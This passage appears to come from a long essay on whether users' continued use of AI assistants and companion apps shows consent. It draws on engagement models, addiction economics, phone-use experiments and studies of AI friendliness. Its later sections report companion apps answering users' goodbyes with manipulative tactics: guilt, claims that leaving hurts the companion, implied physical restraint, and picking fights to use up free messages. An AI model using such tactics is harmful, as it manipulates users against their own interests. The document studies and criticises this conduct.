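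Item t is worth I_t v_t to system 2, where v_t is the value of the item itself and I_t is 1 while system 2 still wants something from the session and 0 after that. For each item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever she would otherwise be doing, so the item's net value is I_t v_t − W. If an item appeals to system 1, the user moves on to the next one automatically. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to leave.

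Without system 1, a user would stay only while staying was worth it to her. The usual reading of engagement, that longer sessions mean happier users, would then be about right.

Take one of Mara's evenings, and let W, the value of the reading in bed that each exchange displaces, be 1. The four exchanges that produce her list are worth 3 each, so they give her a net 4 × (3 − 1) = 8. She then has what she came for. The next sixteen exchanges are worth 0 to her and still displace reading, so they add 16 × (0 − 1) = −16. Going from four exchanges to twenty therefore raises her engagement fivefold but lowers her net value for the evening from 8 to −8.

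I made up these values, and the answer is sensitive to them:

| After the list is done | Total exchanges | Net value to Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Mara stops | 4 | 8 |
| Sixteen more exchanges worth 0 each | 20 | −8 |
| Sixteen more exchanges worth 0.5 each | 20 | 0 |
| Sixteen more exchanges worth 3 each | 20 | 40 |

A provider that only counts exchanges can't tell the three long evenings apart. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a platform that measures only session length can't tell whether its content has become better or just more "moreish", their word for how strongly content makes system 1 want more.

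The model also provides a good argument for the provider. System 2 decides whether to open the app, taking into account what system 1 will do later, so a user who foresees a net loss stays away. If Mara knew her evenings averaged −8, she wouldn't open the app tomorrow, yet she opens it every evening. Either she misjudges the value of those evenings, or the late exchanges are worth more to her than 0. Research on self-control finds that people do misjudge such things, but a critic who says Mara is losing out has to explain why she hasn't noticed.

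Even so, her return shows less than the provider might hope. Kleinberg and colleagues give the expected value of a session as

(v̄ − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

where v̄ is the average value of an item, q is the chance after each item that system 2 wants to go on, and p is the chance that an item appeals to system 1. The first part is what the user gains while she is interested, and the second is what she loses by being stuck afterwards. If v̄ is 3 and q is 3/4, Mara has four useful exchanges on average and gains 8 from them.

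Suppose the provider gradually raises p. Her conversations get longer and she gets less out of them. When p reaches 8/9, an average of eight surplus exchanges follow the four useful ones, and the loss cancels out the gain. If p rises any further, she stops using the assistant, so the provider would see engagement climb steadily and then drop to zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, the p that maximises engagement gives the user a net value of exactly zero. So if Mara is clear-sighted, her return every evening would show only that the assistant leaves her no worse off than having none. She could be coming back to a twelve-exchange conversation with a net value of zero, when a four-exchange version would have given her 8.

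One can object that the model treats system 2's wishes as what the user really wants. The paper openly takes this perspective, and its mathematics can't justify it. Perhaps Mara is as much herself when she enjoys chatting at ten as when she planned to stop at nine. The paper also doesn't treat every appeal to system 1 as bad, since content can become more moreish and more valuable together, up to a point. The items in the model come from a fixed pool, whereas an assistant writes each reply in response to what Mara has just typed.

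Engagement can mislead even when users have no impulsive side. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a user who sees two recommendations at each visit and takes whichever option is best for her, including neither. Popular items suit everybody fairly well, while niche items delight a few users and put off the rest. If those few are rare enough, a platform maximises engagement by never showing anyone a niche item.

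In the paper's model, a mixed policy instead starts by offering one item of each kind and learns from what the user picks. For a platform that gives enough weight to the future, this lowers engagement by about 0.1% and raises users' utility by about 53%. The two effects differ so much because engagement measures whether the user took something, not how much it was worth to her. The percentages come from calculations about imaginary users, so they aren't estimates for any real product. Still, Mara might be much happier with an assistant that planned her whole week on Sunday and then kept quiet. If nobody ever shows her one, her choices each evening may never reveal that preference, even if they are sensible.

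### When everyone else stays

A choice can also depend on what other people choose. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their social media accounts for four weeks, with real money at stake. On average, users wanted $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if other students stayed. But they would have paid $28 to have everyone, including themselves, leave TikTok, and $10 for the same on Instagram.

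Many of these students would rather TikTok didn't exist, but they stay because leaving alone means missing what their friends see. Their daily use can't reveal this preference, because no student can choose for all the others. Anyone who saw only the first pair of figures would think they loved TikTok. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about existing recommendation systems, which they want to rebuild around language models. They think optimising for each person's engagement tends to reproduce collective failures that most users would have rejected in advance.

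The trap is probably weaker for assistants. Mara's conversations are private, and her assistant would work just as well if all her friends deleted theirs. A companion app depends even less on what other people use. But the trap could be strong at work and in education. A job applicant whose rivals all polish their letters with ChatGPT may feel she has to do the same, and she might gladly pay to have everyone stop.

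People can also choose something because it is already popular. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes an experiment, MusicLab, in which people chose among songs by unknown artists that the site ranked by earlier downloads. A few songs dominated, but a song's popularity varied widely between identical versions of the site, and quality predicted popularity poorly. A billion users are strong evidence that an assistant is useful for something, but those users have not each independently judged how it behaves.

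### Do users know best?

Critics who discount Mara's choices have to substitute someone else's judgement, and it isn't obvious whose would be better. This is the sensible part of Zuckerberg's default of trusting the user, which he also applied to AI companions in his interview with Patel. He expects society to find the words to explain why they are valuable and why using them is rational. He could be right, even though he has a financial interest in the claim.

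In the worked example, I set W at 1 because I imagined Mara reading in bed. If she would otherwise lie awake worrying, W might be 0. Then she loses nothing by the sixteen idle exchanges, and the evening is worth 12. Mara is in a much better position than a researcher to know which it is. Likewise, a lonely man who talks to a companion app every night may know very well what his evenings were like before. His choice shows that he prefers the app to an empty evening. He might still prefer a friend, but that wasn't an option that night.

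Asking people what they want has problems too. Answering a survey commits them to nothing, and they may give the answer that sounds respectable. Someone who is embarrassed about her AI companion might report regrets that she doesn't feel. In *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, the economist Murray Rothbard defended choice as evidence of what people want, calling it "demonstrated preference". He distrusted questionnaires because people may value things differently when they talk about them than when they choose.

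Sincere answers can be wrong too. In surveys that Beshears and colleagues cite, workers on average rated their own employer's shares as less risky than a diversified fund. If asked whether they approved of how they had invested their savings, many of these workers would presumably have said yes because of the same mistake that led to their choice.

Rothbard held that an action reveals what a person prefers only at the moment she acts, and that nobody may assume her preferences stay the same afterwards. By that standard, Mara's reply at 9:11 shows that she wanted to reply then, but not that she would want the assistant to try again the next day.

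The case for trusting users is strongest when they choose actively, find out soon whether they chose well, and have tried the alternatives. The cook who has two assistants and always opens the same one for recipes meets all three conditions. He tastes the results within the hour, and it would be unreasonable to claim that he really prefers the other assistant. Mara's choice of the assistant over a paper diary is nearly as good evidence of her preference, assuming that she has used a diary.

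Her late evenings are weaker evidence of what she prefers, because the assistant prompted her to stay and she has never tried one that lets her go when she says goodnight. If she used one for a month, found the evenings too quiet and switched back, critics would have to take seriously the possibility that she likes being kept talking.

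## Habit, addiction and wanting what one does not like

Mara might also switch back because, after a year of long evenings, she was used to them. Economists disagree about how much habitual choices reveal about a person's preferences. According to one well-known theory, even a heroin addict's purchases show what he prefers, while its main rival treats some of them as mistakes by his own standards.

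### The addict who plans ahead

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, call a person potentially addicted to something if consuming more of it now leads her to consume more later. They think people get addicted to work, music, religion and other people as well as to cigarettes and cocaine, so an addiction in their sense needn't be bad.

In their model, a person's satisfaction depends on how much of the habit-forming good she consumes now, c, on everything else she consumes, and on a stock, S, that her past consumption has built up. In its simplest form, the stock changes over time like this:

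dS/dt = c − kS

Here k is the rate at which the effects of past consumption fade. Every evening Mara uses the assistant adds to her stock, and some of the stock fades on evenings when she doesn't.

A larger stock of past use can benefit the user. If the assistant remembers Mara's dentist and sister, each conversation makes the next one more useful, and Becker and Murphy would call her growing use a beneficial addiction. In a harmful addiction, a larger stock leaves the person worse off at any given level of use but makes additional use more valuable to them. For example, someone may now need two hours with a companion app to feel as good as they once did after one.

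The addiction is rational because the person foresees all this. She weighs both the money an evening's chat costs and its effects on her future, and goes ahead only if the evening is worth it. However heavy her use becomes, it then reveals her preference, because she prefers the whole path, including the habit, to the alternatives. Ines, who read about attachment to companion apps and signed up to become attached, is close to being a rational addict.

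The theory explains some familiar facts about addiction. When a habit is strong, the stock has a tipping point above which use climbs and below which it falls to nothing, so people tend to consume a lot or none at all. Quitting a strong addiction all at once also makes sense, because using less tomorrow makes today's use less worthwhile. And a temporary upset such as a divorce can push someone over the tipping point, so that the habit outlasts the upset. That seems quite plausible for a companion app that someone downloads after a breakup.

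Many smokers and drinkers say they want to stop but can't. Becker and Murphy compare them to single people who say they want to marry but can't. Becker and Murphy think people in both groups mean that they will make the change once they find a way whose long-term benefits sufficiently exceed its short-term drawbacks. If Mara complains every morning that she stayed up too late, Becker and Murphy could say that stopping is unpleasant and she hasn't yet found it worth the trouble. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since marrying, unlike closing an app, requires another person's agreement.

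A rational addict also needn't be prudent. Becker and Murphy openly use a weak notion of rationality, under which even someone who cares nothing about next year can be a rational addict. So even if the theory is right about Mara, she may later have good reason to regret what she is doing.

### Plans that fail by bedtime

Gruber and Köszegi, in *Is Addiction “Rational”?* (2001), keep most of this model but drop the assumption that people will later want to do what they now plan to do. They suppose that a person weighs her satisfaction now, U₀, against her satisfaction in later periods, U₁, U₂ and so on, as follows:

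U₀ + β(δU₁ + δ²U₂ + …)

The number δ represents ordinary impatience, which makes each period count a little less than the one before. The number β, also between 0 and 1, further reduces the weight of everything that isn't happening right now. Economists call this extra discount present bias, and it makes people change their minds merely because the moment has arrived.

Suppose that continuing to chat after goodnight is worth 6 to Mara at the time, and the next day's tiredness is worth −8. Let δ be 1 and β be 0.7. In the morning, both the chat and the tiredness lie ahead, so staying up is worth 0.7 × (6 − 8) = −1.4 to her, and she resolves to stop at nine. At ten past nine, only the tiredness still lies ahead, so staying up is worth 6 − 0.7 × 8 = 0.4, and she answers the question about Thursday. The next morning she makes the same resolution again.

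So her reply shows what she wants at ten past nine, but she rejects that preference the morning before and the morning after.

It is hard to tell from people's behaviour which theory is right. Gruber and Köszegi found that when American states announced a rise in cigarette tax, mothers in the birth records they studied smoked less even before the tax took effect. Smokers therefore look ahead, but both theories predict that.

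The theories make different predictions about how people restrain themselves. A rational addict might chew gum to make quitting less unpleasant, but she has no reason to make smoking worse, since she already smokes as much as she planned to. Yet in one study that Gruber and Köszegi describe, smokers tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette above their daily limit.

People also fail to do what they predicted. Among American high-school seniors who smoked, 56% said they wouldn't be smoking in five years, but only 31% of those had quit by then. Among seniors who smoked more than a pack a day, those who had expected to quit were slightly more likely to still be smoking (74%) than those who had expected to continue (72%). A defender of rational addiction could reply that smokers try quitting to find out how hard it is. Gruber and Köszegi admit that this is possible, but they doubt that anyone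 learns so slowly.

They also doubt that the market will solve the problem. If one company sells a shot that makes smoking painful, another can profit by selling a drug that takes the pain away. Similarly, Mara could ask her assistant to stop replying at nine, but she could still open a rival assistant with one tap. Easy switching gives her more freedom as a customer while making it harder to keep to her own plan.

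### Paying people to use their phones less

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) looked for both habit and self-control problems in people's phone use. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

To test for habit, the researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. These participants cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Using the apps less made them want the apps less, so after the payments ended they still spent 19 minutes a day less than the control group for three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the three weeks after that.

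The participants knew about the payments three weeks in advance. A rational addict would have started cutting down straight away, because a weaker habit would make the money easier to earn. The participants cut down only 12% as much as the model predicts for people who take their habits fully into account, and they may not have cut down at all. They predicted quite accurately how the payments would affect their later use, so they understood the habit but barely acted on that understanding.

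To test for self-control problems, the researchers let another randomly chosen group set daily time limits on each app, which took effect the next day. Setting limits was optional and unpaid, but this group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. In the group, 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept using them into the final weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 for three weeks' access to the limits. People with no self-control problem would have little reason to pay for a tool that locks them out of their own apps.

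Allcott and colleagues used these results to estimate their economic model and concluded that self-control problems cause 31% of the use they measured, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than twice the effect of the limits, because overuse today also strengthens the habit that drives use tomorrow. The estimate depends on assumptions, such as how quickly habits fade. The participants were also volunteers in the first months of a pandemic, and the surveys helped them set limits that matched the use they said was ideal. Without that help, fewer people would probably have set any.

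In a later policy brief, *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), the same economists stress how much people differ. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% didn't want to change how much they used their phones.

Their results also give some support to defenders of users' choices. If 31% of the use is a mistake, the other 69% is not, and people can use a product more than they would like and still be much better off with it than without it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs American social media users about $20 billion a year in total, while a single platform may be worth between $50 billion and $300 billion a year to them.

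The experiment didn't cover AI assistants, so its 31% can't simply be applied to them, but it suggests a way to study them. The brief distinguishes addictive features from merely engaging ones. A feature is addictive if people use it in the moment but would choose in advance not to have it. An engaging feature also lengthens use, but it makes people want to allow themselves more time.

By this test, the questions the assistant asks after Mara says goodnight are addictive if she would choose at breakfast to switch them off, and merely engaging otherwise. Mara makes that judgement, so critics can't settle the matter by claiming to know better.

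### Wanting more and liking less

Psychologists have found that people can be driven to seek something without enjoying it much, so use can be misleading even without present bias. They call the drive "wanting" and the pleasure "liking". The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave the tenth cigarette of the day and barely enjoy it.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether this happens with AI. They ran two randomised trials with 3,534 people in the UK. (These are probably also the trials behind Goutbeek's example of a stronger desire to use AI without a gain in well-being, so the two shouldn't count as separate evidence.)

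To vary the assistant's friendliness, the researchers used a steering vector, a set of numbers that they added to the internal activity of a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, as it processed a conversation. Adding the vector made the model act as if it were seeking a relationship with the user. It joked, professed feelings, claimed to have had personal experiences and asked about the user's life. Subtracting the vector made the model cold and formal. The researchers used five settings from −1 to +1, with the unaltered model at 0. When they simulated users asking for a different tone, the steered model's tone hardly changed, so participants were unlikely to undo their setting by asking.

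In the main trial, 2,028 adults signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a setting, a type of conversation (emotional and personal topics or debates about UK policy), and a model that either did or didn't remember earlier conversations. In the other trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered further questions roughly a month later.

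After each conversation, participants rated how engaging they found the model from 0 to 100, which measures their opinion rather than how much they used it. At the first session, the relationship-seeking versions scored 11 points higher than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. Participants found the two equally helpful throughout.

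Meanwhile, their attachment grew. Each week, participants rated how much they agreed that they felt sad their conversations with the AI were over for the week. Their ratings rose by about 2 points a week, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions. But they felt less understood by the AI and less connected to it over time, and this decline was also faster with those versions. Human friendships may develop differently, with mutual understanding deepening as the excitement fades.

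Kirk and colleagues then looked at each participant's own trend. They measured liking by how likeable and engaging the participant found the model, and wanting by the weekly sadness:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The largest group came to want and like the AI more, and if they also used it more as a result, that would be good evidence that they enjoyed it. But 23% wanted it more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues regard as a sign of dependence forming. About one in three of those who came to want the AI more liked it less than before, so a company that took growing demand as a sign of growing enjoyment would have been wrong about them.

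The model's friendliness had a modest effect. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, one more person wanted the AI more while liking it less. That is about four people in a hundred, so most of the 23% who followed this pattern would probably have done so with a cold assistant too. The effect was about twice as strong, at one extra person in every 11, when the relationship-seeking versions also discussed emotional topics, which is closer to what a companion app does.

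Appeal and attachment both peaked at a moderate friendliness setting, around +0.5, and people found the most effusive version off-putting. When the researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, the typical 2025 model was at about +0.3, fairly close to that peak.

Four weeks of this brought no measurable gain in well-being. The relationship-seeking versions left people's emotional health the same as the cold ones did, to within a twentieth of a standard deviation, and didn't measurably change their loneliness or social connections either. Conversations briefly lifted people's mood, but by less as the weeks went on. Participants who discussed emotional topics ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. A comparison with people who had only one session suggests that the political discussions helped a little and the emotional ones didn't,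 but the researchers didn't randomly assign people between the two trials.

These are the best experiments so far on whether people can want an assistant more as they like it less, but their measure of wanting is weak because it is a single question about sadness. People are often sad when something they like ends, and much of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the AI. The classification also depends only on whether each trend went up or down. A participant whose liking fell from 80 to 79 and whose sadness rose from 10 to 11 could be classified as developing a dependence. Participants also still found the friendly versions more engaging at the end, so "liking less" doesn't mean disliking.

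Other results do support the idea that wanting grew. Participants who had talked to the relationship-seeking versions for a month rated themselves about 6 points more likely, on a 100-point scale, to seek AI companionship in future. A single session had no such effect. When the study ended, 44% chose to spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the AI, and they were much sadder about the weekly partings than those who left without saying goodbye.

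The larger limitation for the argument from use to consent is that the researchers decided how much people used the AI. They scheduled the sessions and paid participants £12 an hour, plus bonuses for completing weeks. Participants couldn't extend a session, and they lost money if they left early. So we know that some people's stated wanting and liking diverged, but not whether how much they wanted the AI would have determined how much they used it.

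### When people decide for themselves

Studies that let people choose how much they use an assistant have trouble showing what causes what. Fang and colleagues ran a four-week randomised trial that assigned people to different conditions but also let them choose how much to use a chatbot. According to the summary in *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (Tamai and Dan, 2026), the assigned conditions had no significant effect, but people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and more likely to report problematic use.

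The trial found a link between heavy use and loneliness, but participants chose how much to use the assistant, and lonely people may choose to use it more. The randomised part of the trial doesn't show that heavy use makes people lonely.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, followed users of Character.AI for much longer, surveying 1,182 people and then 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used chatbots most intensively at the start still tended to do so at the second survey, and by then they also used them more for companionship and told them more about themselves. We would expect this if use builds a habit, but people who were keen at the start may just have stayed keen.

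People with higher sustained chatbot use reported lower well-being, even allowing for how they had felt a year earlier. They also spent less time with other people in person, which statistically accounted for much of the link. Zhang and colleagues suggest that chatbots may displace human company.

Their data fit that explanation, but they also fit others. The researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, along with well-being. Falling out with friends, for example, could make someone both miserable and more likely to turn to Character.AI. The links were also small, and 63% of the original participants were missing from the second survey, mostly because they had left the platform that recruited them. The heaviest users were especially likely to be missing.

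About a quarter of the people who came back to the study (108 of 439) had stopped using chatbots altogether, which is evidence against the view that these products are inescapable. But they tended to have used chatbots less intensively to begin with, so we can infer little from them about how hard it is for the heaviest users to stop.

None of this settles whether heavy free use makes people lonely or unhappy.

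### Is it an addiction?

People who say they are addicted to ChatGPT are describing an experience that has no official diagnosis. The DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders, recognises gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction. It doesn't recognise social media addiction, as Allcott and colleagues note in their brief, and it has no entry for addiction to AI. The World Health Organization added a disorder for digital gaming in 2018 but has not added one for AI assistants.

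Researchers have written questionnaires to measure problematic use of ChatGPT, and a high score can be a useful warning. But a questionnaire can't establish a disorder, and questions that suit one activity can mislead when applied to another. Someone who thinks about her assistant all day and gets irritable when it goes down could be dependent on it, or she could be a programmer who needs it to meet a deadline.

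Some users may have a serious problem even without a diagnosis, as gamblers did long before psychiatrists had a name for theirs. But without a diagnosis, a critic can't void a user's consent just by calling her an addict. Even a diagnosis might not be enough, since there is a long dispute about whether people who are undoubtedly addicted can consent.

### Can an addict consent?

Some doctors have tried to treat heroin addiction by prescribing heroin. To test whether this works, researchers have to offer the drug free to people addicted to it, who have to give informed consent. In 2002 the bioethicist Louis Charland objected to plans for such a study in three Canadian cities. According to The Globe and Mail's *Heroin Study Violates Ethics, Academic Says* (2002), he asked how people addicted to heroin could voluntarily join a study that offered them the drug they craved.

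Charland thought that we shouldn't presume addicts are competent to consent, because addiction inherently involves losing the ability to resist the desire for the drug. A related argument, in an abstract on PhilArchive, doesn't depend on cravings. On this view, the impairment is in the addict's values, which lead him to overvalue the drug even when he is neither intoxicated nor in withdrawal. If so, waiting until he is calm to ask for his consent wouldn't help.

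Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu replied in 2006 that addicts can consent. An addict who approaches a research team is likely to be sober and able to think. They regard his desire for heroin as a strong but ordinary appetite that he can resist, like the desire for food or sex. Wanting something harmful also doesn't prove that he is irrational, since plenty of people knowingly do harmful things for pleasure.

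In *Heroin Addiction and Voluntary Choice*, Henden takes a position between them. He agrees with Charland that we shouldn't presume competence, but thinks Charland gives the wrong reason. This seems right, because a choice can be less than voluntary even when the person could resist the desire behind it. A man who could refuse the heroin but would then face withdrawal and a dealer's prices isn't in a good position to bargain.

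Applied to assistants, Charland's argument fails for most heavy users. Most people in the phone experiment who could set limits kept to them for weeks, and about a quarter of the Character.AI users who answered the second survey had quit. These people were evidently able to resist. A few users may not be, but their hours of use won't identify them, because someone who could stop at any time may enjoy chatting enough to spend just as long on it.

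The argument about values is harder to dismiss and more dangerous. It might fit a user who has given up her friends and her sleep for a companion and sees nothing wrong with it. But to apply it, somebody has to decide how much a companion is worth. By similar reasoning, a sceptic could say that monks and mountaineers lack the capacity to consent to their way of life. And if a heavy user did lack that capacity, someone else would have to decide for her whether to keep the app, which few critics of these products would want.

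So Foddy and Savulescu have the stronger argument about most users. But they defend only an addict's capacity to consent, which helps a provider less than it might hope. Patients in a heroin trial use that capacity when a researcher explains the study, asks whether they want to take part and waits for an answer. Mara has the capacity too, but nobody has asked her about the long evenings, so the provider cannot treat her capacity as consent to them.

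The timing of the question also matters. The addict in Foddy and Savulescu's defence is sober and approaches the researchers of his own accord. Mara would come closest to that by deciding over breakfast how the assistant should behave in the evening. When she replies at ten past nine, she is more like someone who already has the drug in front of him. Even if her reply is voluntary, that is a poor time to settle a general policy.

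The two cases also differ in who makes the offer. The researchers in a heroin trial want to know whether the treatment helps, and an ethics committee can stop them. The maker of a companion app earns money as long as the attachment lasts, and the request to stay may come from the companion itself.

*Providing free heroin to addicts participating in research* suggests that both sides misunderstand voluntariness, and that we should judge case by case because some addicts can consent and others can't. The same approach would suit AI assistants well. Suppose that in her third year with an AI companion, Ines goes on holiday for two weeks without it, misses it and has a good time anyway. When she gets home, the company asks her plainly whether she wants another year, and she says yes. She has consented, even though she might score badly on a questionnaire about dependence.

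Suppose another user, Tom, cancels his subscription every Sunday morning and renews it every Sunday night. Like the unwilling addict described by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, he wants to use the assistant but wishes he didn't want to. Perhaps both decisions are voluntary, but the company can't treat the decision to renew as his real answer just because it makes money from it.

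## Manipulation and dark patterns in conversation

Suppose Tom cancels his subscription to an AI companion, and later that day it sends him a message saying it can't bear to lose him. He renews. Many people would say the message manipulated him, though philosophers disagree about what that means. Even if he was manipulated, the company may still be able to count his renewal as agreement, though many people would conclude that it can't.

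### Hidden, unsound or indifferent

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decision by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by asking what was affecting them. Persuasion and coercion are usually open. People who discover they were manipulated feel "played" because they didn't understand their own motives at the time.

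Mara's case could fit this definition. She thinks the hint about Thursday is an afterthought. If the company put it there because people find hints hard to ignore, and she can't easily find that out, the influence is hidden and exploits a weakness.

Guilt trips fit less well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) objects that guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure are hard to miss, yet people commonly call them manipulation. Susser and colleagues suspect that someone who openly guilts another person has usually tried to hide the strategy and failed. They argue that once the target notices it, she can take it into account like any other influence. That seems too optimistic, because Tom may know what the message is for and still feel terrible about ignoring it.

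The philosopher Robert Noggle's account handles guilt trips better. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) begins with the broad idea that manipulation gets a person to do something she wasn't initially inclined to do, which is also true of good advice. In earlier work, Noggle proposed that beliefs should fit the evidence, desires should fit the person's reasons, and emotions should fit the situation. A manipulator tries to push one of these away from where he himself thinks it should be. Lies do this to beliefs and guilt trips do it to emotions, whether or not the target notices.

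This account allows some appeals to guilt by an assistant. Guilt is a fitting emotion for a user who says she is about to drive home after four drinks, but not for one who says she is going to bed.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) Manipulation*, agrees that manipulation is sometimes overt and argues that it is careless influence. The manipulator chooses a method because it works and doesn't care whether it shows his target any reasons. He doesn't need to want her to reason badly. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk later dropped the word "carelessness" because it suggested laziness, whereas many manipulators plan carefully.

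Klenk's account is the easiest to apply to an assistant because the other two require intentions, and it is unclear whether a language model has intentions of that kind. Its maker may not have intended a particular reply either. If the model picked up the hints in training because users answered them, perhaps neither it nor the company meant to exploit Mara, but the process that produced the hint was still indifferent to her reasons. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, a post in the same blog series as *Rethinking Manipulation*, focuses on influence that isn't accidental, which is a weaker requirement than intention.

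A company can also form the intention later. If its analysts notice that a certain reply to "goodnight" adds a minute to the average session, and its managers keep the reply for that reason, it no longer matters much that the model first produced it by chance.

Klenk's account may cover too much, since a barista who smiles to get tips is also indifferent to whether the smile gives anyone a reason. It is also hard to apply to an assistant, because that requires knowing why the model produces one reply and not another, and the evidence is mostly in the provider's training records, which Mara can't see.

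### When the dark pattern is a sentence

Designers call an interface a "dark pattern" when it steers people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, to the provider's benefit. One example is a website that lets visitors accept all cookies with one click but requires several clicks to refuse them. Laws restrict some of these designs.

Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026), in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, list 37 dark patterns that could apply to assistants. They cover data collection, misleading information, engagement, false emotional connection and spending. Five of them bear closely on whether a user stays or leaves:

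- Infinite scrolling becomes a conversation without a natural end, because each reply closes with a follow-up question, a suggestion or a teaser.
- Reduced friction makes staying easier than going. ChatGPT has shown some users a pop-up suggesting a break, in which "Keep chatting" was a large black button and the way out was small text reading "This was helpful".
- Gamification rewards people for coming back. Replika has offered users a reward for logging in every day for a week, and they can spend such rewards on clothes for their companion.
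- Playing on emotions makes the user feel guilty or ashamed about going.
- Accounts that are difficult to delete get in the way of people who want to leave for good.

The list shows what can go wrong but not how often. Joshi and colleagues compiled it by reviewing dark patterns that researchers had described in other technologies, working out which could apply to chatbots and looking for examples. They call the impacts on users hypothetical, and they accept that some people want some of these features, such as a companion that acts out emotions. But they think designers should never play on users' emotions.

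A cookie banner is the same for every visitor, so a critic can photograph it and a regulator can order the company to redraw it. An assistant may answer Mara's goodnight differently tomorrow, which makes a manipulative reply harder to document and correct. Someone also designs a cookie banner, but Joshi and colleagues point out that a chatbot's dark patterns can emerge from the model without anyone intending them. They add that platforms differ in how often their chatbots use these patterns, which suggests that design choices still matter.

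Leaving also becomes a social act, because people say goodbye to assistants in a way they don't to websites. Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, in *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, note that decades of research have found that people are polite to computers while denying it. They think assistants can exploit the habits people use to maintain relationships, such as answering questions and comforting someone who is upset.

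The examples come from interviews, chat logs and test conversations run for the study. ChatGPT and Claude often praised a request, answered it and then offered something more, such as other ways to cook potatoes. The romantic companions were blunter, and when a user worried about missing a nine o'clock curfew, one replied that a few more minutes wouldn't hurt. Some users said that companions picked fights with them, and one had noticed that arguments quickly used up the free messages, after which users had to pay to continue.

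The offer of potato recipes and the reply about the curfew both prolong a conversation, but they aren't equally bad. The offer is easy to ignore and might be useful. The reply gives the user a bad reason to do something that could get her into trouble.

### What happens after goodbye

The best evidence on how assistants respond when people try to leave comes from De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots by searching three sets of conversations for 60 expressions such as "gtg" and "ttyl". They found a farewell in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with the early chatbot Cleverbot, 11.5% of 20,810 with the well-being app Flourish, and 11.8% of 2,198 from an earlier study of loneliness.

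Most conversations end without a goodbye. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, and at some of the longest lengths they appeared in over half. De Freitas and colleagues infer that more engaged users are more likely to signal that they are leaving. They may be right, but they searched the whole of each conversation, and any given phrase is more likely to appear in a longer one.

They then tested six companion apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. For each app they held 200 conversations, with the language model GPT-4o writing the user's side. After four exchanges they sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative.

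PolyBuzz gave manipulative replies to 59% of farewells, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.AI to 26.5%, Chai to 13.5% and Flourish to none. The paper's headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the first five apps. The average for all six is 31%. The "nearly half" in the paper's closing discussion matches neither average.

The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics, and some replies used more than one. The most common, in 34% of them, was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that leaving would hurt the companion (21%), pressed the user to answer a question (20%) or hinted at something she would miss if she left (16%). In 13% the companion wrote as if it could physically stop her, and in 3% it ignored her goodbye.

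These percentages are shares of the manipulative replies only. The emotional-neglect tactic, in which the companion claims that leaving would hurt it, followed about 8% of all farewells to the five apps. Joshi and colleagues give the 21% without making clear that it is a share of manipulative replies, so the tactic sounds more common than it was.

The test shows that these apps readily produce such replies, even after only four exchanges. It doesn't measure how often real users receive them, because no real users took part. The researchers also picked popular characters at random on three of the apps, and a character who grabs the user's arm may be doing what people who chose a possessive vampire wanted. But that doesn't justify a similar reply to someone who opened a friendly companion to talk about her day. Flourish produced no such replies, which suggests that an app can hold a warm conversation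 without them, although one app isn't enough to show which design choices prevented them.

### Jessie has one more thing to say

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues ran three experiments with a combined 3,458 US adults (their abstract says 3,300). In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie. A pop-up then told them their time was up and had them choose one of three farewells to send. Jessie answered with either a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, which the researchers took from the apps and assigned at random. Participants could then leave or chat for up to ten more minutes.

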